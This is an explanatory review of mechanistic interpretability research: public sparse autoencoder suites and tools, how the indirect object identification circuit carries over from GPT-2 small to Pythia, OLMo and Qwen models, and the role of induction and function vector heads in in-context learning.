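An SAE works only on the kind of activations it was trained on. One trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, can't be used on Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096. Even if the two streams had the same width, the SAE wouldn't transfer, because each model learns its own directions. A researcher who wants to study features therefore has to choose a model with published SAEs or train some first. Loading a published SAE takes minutes, and the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows how to do it in a few lines of code.

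The main exception is a fine-tuned version of the same model. McDougall and colleagues made their chat dictionaries by training the base model's dictionaries a little further on the chat model's own answers. They cite earlier DeepMind work that found most features carry over from the base model to the chat model. So a free dictionary draws people to a family of related models, but rarely to models outside it.

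Shared dictionaries also make results easier to compare. When a paper reports on a numbered feature in a public dictionary, anyone can load that feature and check the description. Zhengfu He and colleagues hoped their suite would become a "common language" for the field. GPT-2 small's well-studied circuit had offered a similar advantage.

But everyone who uses a dictionary inherits its faults. Google DeepMind says it trained Gemma Scope 2 with a technique that fixes certain flaws discovered in the first Gemma Scope, and those flaws may well have affected studies based on the first suite. According to its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had by then moved its own research away from improving SAEs, for reasons that a later section covers, but it released the new suite as a tool for others. The post also says that ARENA, a training course popular with newcomers, would switch its exercises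 to Gemma Scope 2, so a new group of researchers will presumably learn the subject on Gemma 3.

### Neuronpedia and open circuit tracing

Even with a free SAE, a researcher has to run the model and work out what each feature responds to. Neuronpedia, a free and open-source website created by Johnny Lin, does much of this work in advance. A visitor can look up a feature, read the texts on which it is most active, test it on a new sentence, or strengthen it and see how the model's answer changes. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, none of this requires setup or a GPU. The site also holds data on 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

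Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained neurons, and turned to SAE research in early 2024. When it announced the change, the SAEs it listed were for GPT-2 small. The SAE suites for Gemma and Llama arrived later that year, and visitors could then explore much newer models just as easily.

In 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open library for tracing circuits through features. Participants in its fellowship programme led the work with the research group Decode Research. The library replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, runs a prompt, and computes how strongly each active feature directly affects later features and the scores for the next token. It also tracks what the transcoders fail to reproduce, so the user can see how much of the computation remains unexplained. The result is an attribution graph, which the user can check by changing a feature's value and seeing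 whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The *circuit-tracer* library requires transcoders for the whole model, so it works only on models for which someone has already trained them. The table of supported models on its PyPI page lists Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. It does not include GPT-2 small or Pythia.

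Newer models can be less convenient to use. Gemma 2 2B, released in 2024, runs in the library's standard mode, which uses TransformerLens, and its tutorial works on Google Colab's free GPUs. Gemma 3 needs an alternative mode, which the page describes as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. Someone who wants to learn circuit tracing quickly therefore still has good reason to choose Gemma 2 2B.

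### The choice of models in 2026

Without a count of papers by model, the list of models on Neuronpedia is probably the best indication of which models researchers are now interested in. In mid-October 2026 the site listed 40. They included 18 Gemma models, from the second, third and fourth generations, and 12 from Alibaba's Qwen family. There were also three Llama models, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, one Pythia model and GPT-2 small. These figures overstate Gemma's share of research, since the site lists base and chat versions separately and a single release can add ten entries. They show that Qwen now has more models with ready-made tools than Llama does. Such tools are no longer limited to small models, since 14 of the 40 have more than 10 billion parameters.

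Qwen's rise fits the same pattern. Its models come in many sizes, and Neuronpedia credits Alibaba with a suite of its own, Qwen Scope. Individuals contributed several other entries, including David Chanin's SAEs for Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. One person can evidently now train SAEs for selected layers, which makes the large suites less of a reason to choose a model. Researchers who need every layer still depend mostly on what a company or a large group has released.

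Researchers still use the older models alongside the new ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on Gemma Scope 2. But when Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) presented a new software framework in *MURANO* in August, they demonstrated it on GPT-2 small, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the first two to repeat published results. The third demonstration needed an SAE, so they took a feature from Gemma Scope that is active on mentions of California. They used it in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, for which Gemma Scope has no SAEs, so the feature must have come from the base model.

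Pythia is more limited. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as Chinchilla a year earlier. The text is almost entirely English and was split into passages of at most 2,048 tokens, which rules out most research on other languages or long documents. Biderman and colleagues found that the models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did badly at simple arithmetic and trivia questions, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. These models take the least compute to study, but they are no use for explaining how models do such tasks. The newer tools also give Pythia users little help, since Neuronpedia includes only the smallest Pythia model.

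Researchers still study the questions that Pythia was built for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, has one chapter on how mechanisms develop during training and another on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. The second opens with OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can study many of the same questions in a far more capable model. However, the two OLMo models on Neuronpedia have 7 and 32 billion parameters. A study that follows one mechanism through many model sizes, starting with models that run on a laptop, still has few alternatives to Pythia.

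## The indirect object identification circuit, from GPT-2 small to larger models

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. Wang and colleagues point out that a simple procedure solves it: list the names (Mary, John, John), discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining one. They claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. Other researchers have since looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, the Pythia suite and several newer models.

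### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly change the scores of the two names, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the early layers. Ordinary activation patching is a poor tool for this, because a change to one head also alters every later head that reads its output. They therefore introduced path patching, which isolates one head's direct effect on one receiver (either the final scores or an input to later heads). It has three steps:

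1. Run the model on the sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again. Take the chosen head's output from the copy, hold every other head at its original value, and record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

This search turned up seven classes of heads. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

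| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | The first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | The first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | The second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | "Mary" |
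| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | The names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The final "to" | Varies |

The model first detects that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and write its position into the residual stream. The induction heads do this too, but less directly, using the output of the previous-token heads. As in the "Mr Dursley" example, this leads the induction heads to attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Normally they would predict "went", but in this circuit their output marks the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does so.

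At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They pass it to the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers raise the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this by calculating what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

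The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the place where the first "John" stands. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. For example, swapping the first two names reverses the information about position but leaves the repeated name the same. The results roughly fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

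where $p$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 if the name information is right, 0 if it concerns a random name and −1 if it is reversed. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, which means that these heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

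The two negative name movers attend to the names much as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that this keeps the model from being confidently wrong, which the training loss penalises heavily. The behaviour also fits McDougall and colleagues' later account of head 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, since the model already predicts "Mary" by layer 10 and the name appears earlier in the text.

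Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Anyone looking for this circuit in another model has to allow for backup heads, because a head may matter a great deal in normal operation even if knocking it out changes little.

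The account also leaves out the MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Its faithfulness, measured by average logit difference, is

$$\frac{3.10}{3.56} = 87\%$$

Errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5 on one sentence and 2 on another, while the circuit has 2 on the first and 5 on the second. Both average 3.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100% even though it is off by 3 on each sentence.

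A faithful circuit can still lack important parts. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and a few weaker heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so it would be the better explanation by faithfulness alone. It presumably came closer in part because it had no heads that lower the correct answer's logit.

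Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Researchers knock out the same set of heads in the circuit and in the full model, then check that the two perform alike. If the full model has a backup that the circuit lacks, it will do much better. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only try a sample. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or a whole class of heads at a time, whereas the 13-head circuit did badly. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap, they found some for which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues had no explanation for them.

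Minimality requires that removing any head from the circuit changes its performance, at least when some other heads have also been removed. All 26 heads passed, but removing the weakest changed performance by only about 1% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore a good account of how GPT-2 small usually does the task, but not a complete list of the parts that can do it.

### Changed prompts and smaller parts

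All three tests used sentences from 15 templates, but the explanation can also be tested on other sentences. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

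The prediction was right in direction, but the model still chose correctly in about three quarters of cases, which the simple procedure can't explain. Wang and colleagues saw that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern their analysis had not covered. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines such variants, including prompts with several mentions of the indirect object. It notes that few circuit studies had tried prompts outside the format used to discover the circuit.

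Other researchers have repeated the analysis with units smaller than attention heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the task through sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit closely matched the circuit of heads, but varied subtly with whether Mary or John came first, which earlier work had ignored. In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi split each head's weight matrices into separate directions and found that the name movers combine several overlapping functions. "Name mover" therefore describes what these heads do on this task, which may not be all they do.

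### The same circuit in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and roughly three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. A few heads again had most of the direct effect on the scores, but some of them did not attend to both names, which suggested more complicated behavior.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick then studied GPT-2 medium in detail in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), using path patching on 1,000 sentences. They found every kind of component from the original circuit, but the negative name mover behaved differently. In GPT-2 medium, it attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", which helps the model choose the right name. By their measure, it contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

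Merullo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model uses the same heads for other tasks. In the Colored Objects task, a prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose correctly only 49.6% of the time. The researchers took the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of 32, or 78%, were in both circuits. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to determine what to copy. In the name task, S-inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from a word, whereas in the colour task, heads called content gatherers steer them toward one.

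The S-inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all three colours and so did not help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the name circuit. Both results concern a single model, but they make it more plausible that the findings carry over to others. A general method for choosing among several candidates is useful in far more texts than a method for sentences about Mary and John, so other models are more likely to learn it.

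### Four tasks across the Pythia suite

The largest study of the circuit across model sizes is by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They examined all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models on four tasks that GPT-2 small had made familiar:

- the name task
- Greater-Than, the task about the end year of a war
- Gendered-Pronoun, where it has to follow "Paul" with "he"
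- subject-verb agreement, where it has to follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"

They tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters, but traced circuits only in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion because tracing takes a lot of compute.

Because path patching at every checkpoint would have taken too long, Tigges and colleagues used a faster method that estimates from gradients how much each connection matters. They then looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. This figure can't be compared with the 87% for GPT-2 small, because they chose 80% in advance as a threshold and replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence with the opposite answer instead of with averages.

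Pythia 70M, the smallest model, never learned the name task, but by the end of training the other models all did about equally well on each task. At all the sizes studied, the name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, and the models began to pick the right name at the same time or shortly afterwards. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. The models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the name task soonest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same pace as the 160M model.

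Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, with nine-tenths of training remaining. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. Labels assigned to heads at one checkpoint could therefore be wrong at a later one.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They reverse-engineered the circuit in the finished Pythia 160M and measured three of its steps at many checkpoints in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

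1. Name movers and copy-suppression heads change the scores of the names.
2. S-inhibition heads direct the name movers.
3. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads.

They scored each step by dividing the effect of knocking out the named heads by the effect of knocking out every head that could contribute. For example, if removing the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and removing all heads' influence on them lowers it by 2.0, the score is 60%. The first step scored above 70% and the others generally above 50%, with no large shifts once the circuit had formed. This is good evidence that the explanation held while the heads changed, though the standard for the third step was lenient, since a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and a check by hand to qualify.

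Circuits also tended to be larger in larger models. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for both the name task and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than and 0.6 for Gendered-Pronoun. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation of 0.72 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The averages also include early checkpoints, whose circuits Tigges and colleagues say are generally not meaningful. A larger circuit may still be a smaller share of the model, since Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 attention heads and Pythia 160M has 144.

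### What differed in Pythia, and why the tasks matter

Two differences affect the explanation of how the circuit works. First, the circuit in Pythia 160M, the smallest model that can do the task, has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those in other Pythia models, and relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. Second, copy suppression helps in Pythia. Both names already have high scores when the copy suppression heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has appeared more often, "John". In GPT-2 small, the same kind of head lowers the score of "Mary", the correct answer.

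Copy suppression is a clear example of a component that carries over between models but plays a different role in the explanation. Someone who found copy-suppression heads in a new model could not predict from GPT-2 small whether removing them would improve or worsen the answer. The negative name mover in GPT-2 medium also improves the answer, so GPT-2 small, where researchers first described copy suppression, may be the exception.

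Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, and think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. They also acknowledge that they studied only one family of models, Pythia. Both limits are serious. The choice of tasks favours agreement, because a 12-billion-parameter model has little to gain from a different method on tasks where a 160-million-parameter model does just as well. The Pythia models were also trained on the same text, which could by itself explain why name movers appeared at similar times. The study shows that one explanation can hold across an 18-fold increase in size when almost everything else stays fixed.

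### Tests in newer models

Researchers still try new methods on the original model, GPT-2 small. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (November 2026) uses it for its indirect object identification experiments. But three single-author papers from 2026 tested newer model families on the task.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with two models from the Allen Institute. OLMo 1B has a conventional design, and OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns, knocked out each type, and measured how often the model's top prediction was still the right name. A different type mattered most in each model:

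| Model | Accuracy before | Most important type | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous-token | −82 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | Name mover | −18 |

Knocking out the five strongest name movers in Pythia 1B even raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu concludes that these heads reflect the answer without producing it, which seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues. But the same test would have missed the name movers in GPT-2 small, where knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over. When Xu removed name movers and S-inhibition heads together from Pythia 1B, the model began to favor the wrong name, which suggests that both types matter. Previous-token heads probably serve many purposes besides this task, so removing them could damage the model more generally. The results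 show that the models depend on these types of heads to very different degrees, but not that they use different algorithms.

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, preferring the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the model's performance as nearly perfect by logit difference, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. Prompts and scoring rules account for some of the variation, but a result so close to chance suggests a problem in how Xu tested that model.

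In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many attention heads he had to remove to cut a model's logit difference by 80%. He had to remove five in Pythia 160M, two in Pythia 1.4B and three in Pythia 6.9B, but only one in each of three Qwen2.5 models (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B). He attributes the lower counts in Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. He argues that frontier models, most of which use a similar design, may be easier to study than people assume.

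That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, groups of seven heads share some components, so a single removal can disrupt all seven. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, and removing one head there also destroyed their recall of facts. Damage that early probably breaks much of the model's processing, so it is weak evidence of how the model chooses a name. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data and recipe. He did not check whether any head acts as a name mover or an S-inhibition head.

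Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, along with three GPT-2 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. He studied small sets of directions in a model's activations rather than individual heads. He looked for sets that are necessary and sufficient for a task, meaning that removing the set should reduce performance to near chance and keeping only that set should preserve it. In all six models, indirect object identification depends on two such sets at different places in the computation. A linear transformation predicts the second set from the first, and it transfers from one family of models to another.

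This is the best evidence that very different models do something similar on this task. A two-stage process also fits the original account, in which the model detects the repeated name and then chooses the other one. But many arrangements of heads could produce the same two stages, and Schiffman did not look for Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads.

### Levels reached

The table applies the four levels of carrying over to the circuit from GPT-2 small.

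| Level | Largest model | What held |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | Pythia 2.8B for path patching, Qwen2.5 32B for Schiffman's method | Both gave results that researchers could interpret |
| The same kind of component exists | Pythia 2.8B, or OLMoE 1B-7B by Xu's looser test | Name movers and S-inhibition heads recur, but Pythia 160M lacks duplicate-token heads |
| The same explanation holds | Pythia 2.8B, in part | The three main steps hold, but copy suppression helps the answer instead of hurting it |
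| The same numbers hold | None | Name movers appear at similar times across Pythia sizes, but the number of heads and their importance vary |

Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, is an open model with about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. It is not a frontier model, and nobody appears to have published a test of this circuit in one.

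## Induction heads, from two-layer models to large ones

The circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small includes four induction heads. Researchers at Anthropic had already found such heads in much smaller models, and in 2022 they proposed that these heads account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt. Researchers have since found induction heads in a model with 66 billion parameters, but experiments published in 2025 cast serious doubt on the 2022 proposal.

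### How two heads continue a pattern

In the "Mr Dursley" example, a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer together predict "urs". The two heads continue the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A is "D" and B is "urs". The previous-token head records at B that A came just before. At the second A, the induction head uses that record to locate B, attends to it and raises its score as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

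A one-layer model can't do this because of the way heads choose where to attend. Leaving out normalisation and constants, a head at token $i$ gives an earlier token $j$ the attention score

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices. In the first layer, $x_j$ describes only token $j$ and perhaps its position, so "urs" gets the same score whatever came before it. In the second layer, the stream also holds what the previous-token head wrote, so $x_j = e_j + p_j$, where $e_j$ describes token $j$ and $p_j$ describes token $j-1$. The score now includes the term $(W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K p_j)$, and training can make this term large whenever token $j-1$ is the same as token $i$.

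Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how induction heads work in models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They left out MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. In the two-layer model they analysed, a single previous-token head provided input to several induction heads. To check their account, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights and found that the matching part of each induction head favours identical tokens and the copying part raises the score of the attended token. The paper did not apply the account to larger models.

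### Thirty-four models and one abrupt change

Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed up with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which tracked 34 models through training. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs. Six others, which they called full-scale, ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The rest had a modified design or different training data.

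Because MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. This definition made it possible to count induction heads in models of any size, but a head can meet it without working in the way Elhage and colleagues described. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2 that uses the model's position vectors. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

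In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

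### Six arguments, and where each applies

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning and rated the evidence for each argument by type of model. The table summarizes their ratings.

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Correlational |
| Changing the design so that the heads form sooner also brings in-context learning forward | Experimental | Weak |
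| Knocking out the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | No test |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | No test | A few examples |
| The known mechanism should help prediction and could extend to abstract patterns | Analysis of weights | Partial |
| Measurements look alike from small models to large ones | Does not apply | Analogy |

For its second argument, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" lets each head blend a token's key (the vector $W_K x_j$ above) with the key of the token before it. A single layer can then do induction without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The experiment is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the abrupt change, but it included no models with more than two layers.

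Knocking out heads gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the induction heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues were less sure that they accounted for most of it, because attention heads and MLPs can also produce it together. They had no such results for the full-scale models. They estimated that the compute needed for a full set of knockouts grows as the 1.33rd power of the parameter count, so testing a model 1,000 times the size takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

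The fourth argument rests on individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One passed the test on random tokens and also attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same pair of categories. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy text literally, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning they provide.

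The correlation in large models is also weaker than it first appears. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each full-scale model, each at about twice the training step of the one before. In the smaller full-scale models, only one checkpoint falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They also pointed out that something else might cause both changes. For instance, models may learn at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Larger models have more heads and so more room for these other mechanisms.

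Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale models and that induction heads appear to contribute strongly to some of those models' remarkable behaviours. This is fair as a claim that the heads exist in large models, but it overstates the evidence for their role, which the team had tested causally only in small models.

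*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to Meta's OPT-66B, which is about five times the size of the largest model Anthropic had searched. It reports that a small set of the model's heads both find the earlier match and copy what followed. These heads overlapped to varying degrees with the heads that mattered for particular tasks.

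### Function vector heads

Olsson and colleagues noted that "in-context learning" has another common meaning, few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few worked examples, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and the model has to complete a new one. Their measure didn't capture this ability well. A two-layer model scored about as high on it as one with 13 billion parameters, although larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples.

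Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested few-shot learning directly in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, which earlier researchers had found to carry a compact representation of the task. To identify an FV head, they did the following:

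1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer teaches the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measure how much the right answer gains.

Induction heads and function vector (FV) heads are mostly different heads. When Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by FV score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and the other five had an overlap of 5–15%. But FV heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high FV scores.

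This correlation affects how knockout experiments should be interpreted. Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) and the OPT-66B study had both found that few-shot accuracy falls when induction heads are removed. Yin and Steinhardt found the same at first. They then repeated the experiment on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, but spared the top FV heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced it substantially.

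In Pythia 70M, induction heads and FV heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but in larger models FV heads had an increasingly larger effect than induction heads. Someone who studied only the smallest model would have greatly overestimated the role of induction heads in the larger ones. On the loss-based measure, induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though this gap narrowed with size. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to name two different abilities.

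Yin and Steinhardt's selection method favours FV heads. They picked FV heads by their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads by where those heads attend on random tokens, so it is less surprising that FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. They selected and tested the heads on separate tasks, which guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this bias. Their result for induction heads doesn't depend on this comparison, however. Large models can lose their induction heads and keep most of their few-shot accuracy, provided that the FV heads remain.

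Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so FV heads can't explain the start of that rise. Many heads that ended up as FV heads had scored high on induction early on, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. Olsson and colleagues likewise considered their case for induction heads stronger at the moment of the abrupt change than at the end of training.

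### Copying tokens and copying words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of induction head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy a whole word or name, even one like "waxwing" that takes up several tokens. A head is probably carrying the word as a unit if patching in its output makes a later token of the word more likely before the model has produced the first one. Few heads were among the strongest of both types.

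Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms, and removed each type of head in turn. In Llama 2 7B, removing token heads stopped the model from copying random tokens but left translation intact. Removing concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since both types of head can do this. With its 32 strongest token heads removed (of 1,024 heads in all), the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. After the same treatment, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

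Concept heads and FV heads also do different jobs in translation. Feucht and colleagues took the output of concept heads during a Spanish-to-Italian translation and patched it into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. Llama 2 7B then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they patched FV heads instead, the output language changed but the word's meaning stayed the same.

These results partly support the 2022 guess that large models do a looser, more abstract kind of induction. They also show that the standard test on random tokens is a poor way to find the heads responsible, because it mainly detects token copying. The four models are about the same size, so the study can't show whether the balance between the two types of head shifts in larger models. The balance may also depend on training, since removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on far less text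 than the other three.

### A test from 2026

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion to the study of the name task, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. He again knocked out heads chosen by their attention patterns, and compared the damage with that from knocking out random heads in the same layers. He reports that a circuit of three to six heads is necessary in every model.

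The evidence is weak for the three largest models. With all heads intact, Pythia 1B predicted the right token in only 4.05% of Xu's test sequences, OLMo 1B in 1.00% and OLMoE in 4.80%. Removing a few heads can eliminate these few correct predictions, but because the intact models nearly always fail the test, it provides little evidence of how they normally copy text.

### Levels reached

The evidence that induction heads exist extends to much larger models than the evidence for how much of a model's behaviour they explain.

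| Level | Largest model | What held |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | OPT-66B | Researchers could score heads for induction and test their importance |
| The same kind of component exists | OPT-66B | A small set of heads finds earlier matches and copies what followed |
| The same explanation holds, for copying | Llama 3 8B | Exact copying depends on token induction heads |
| The same explanation holds, for in-context learning | Llama 2 7B, in part | The heads matter for the loss-based measure, but little for few-shot accuracy above 1 billion parameters |
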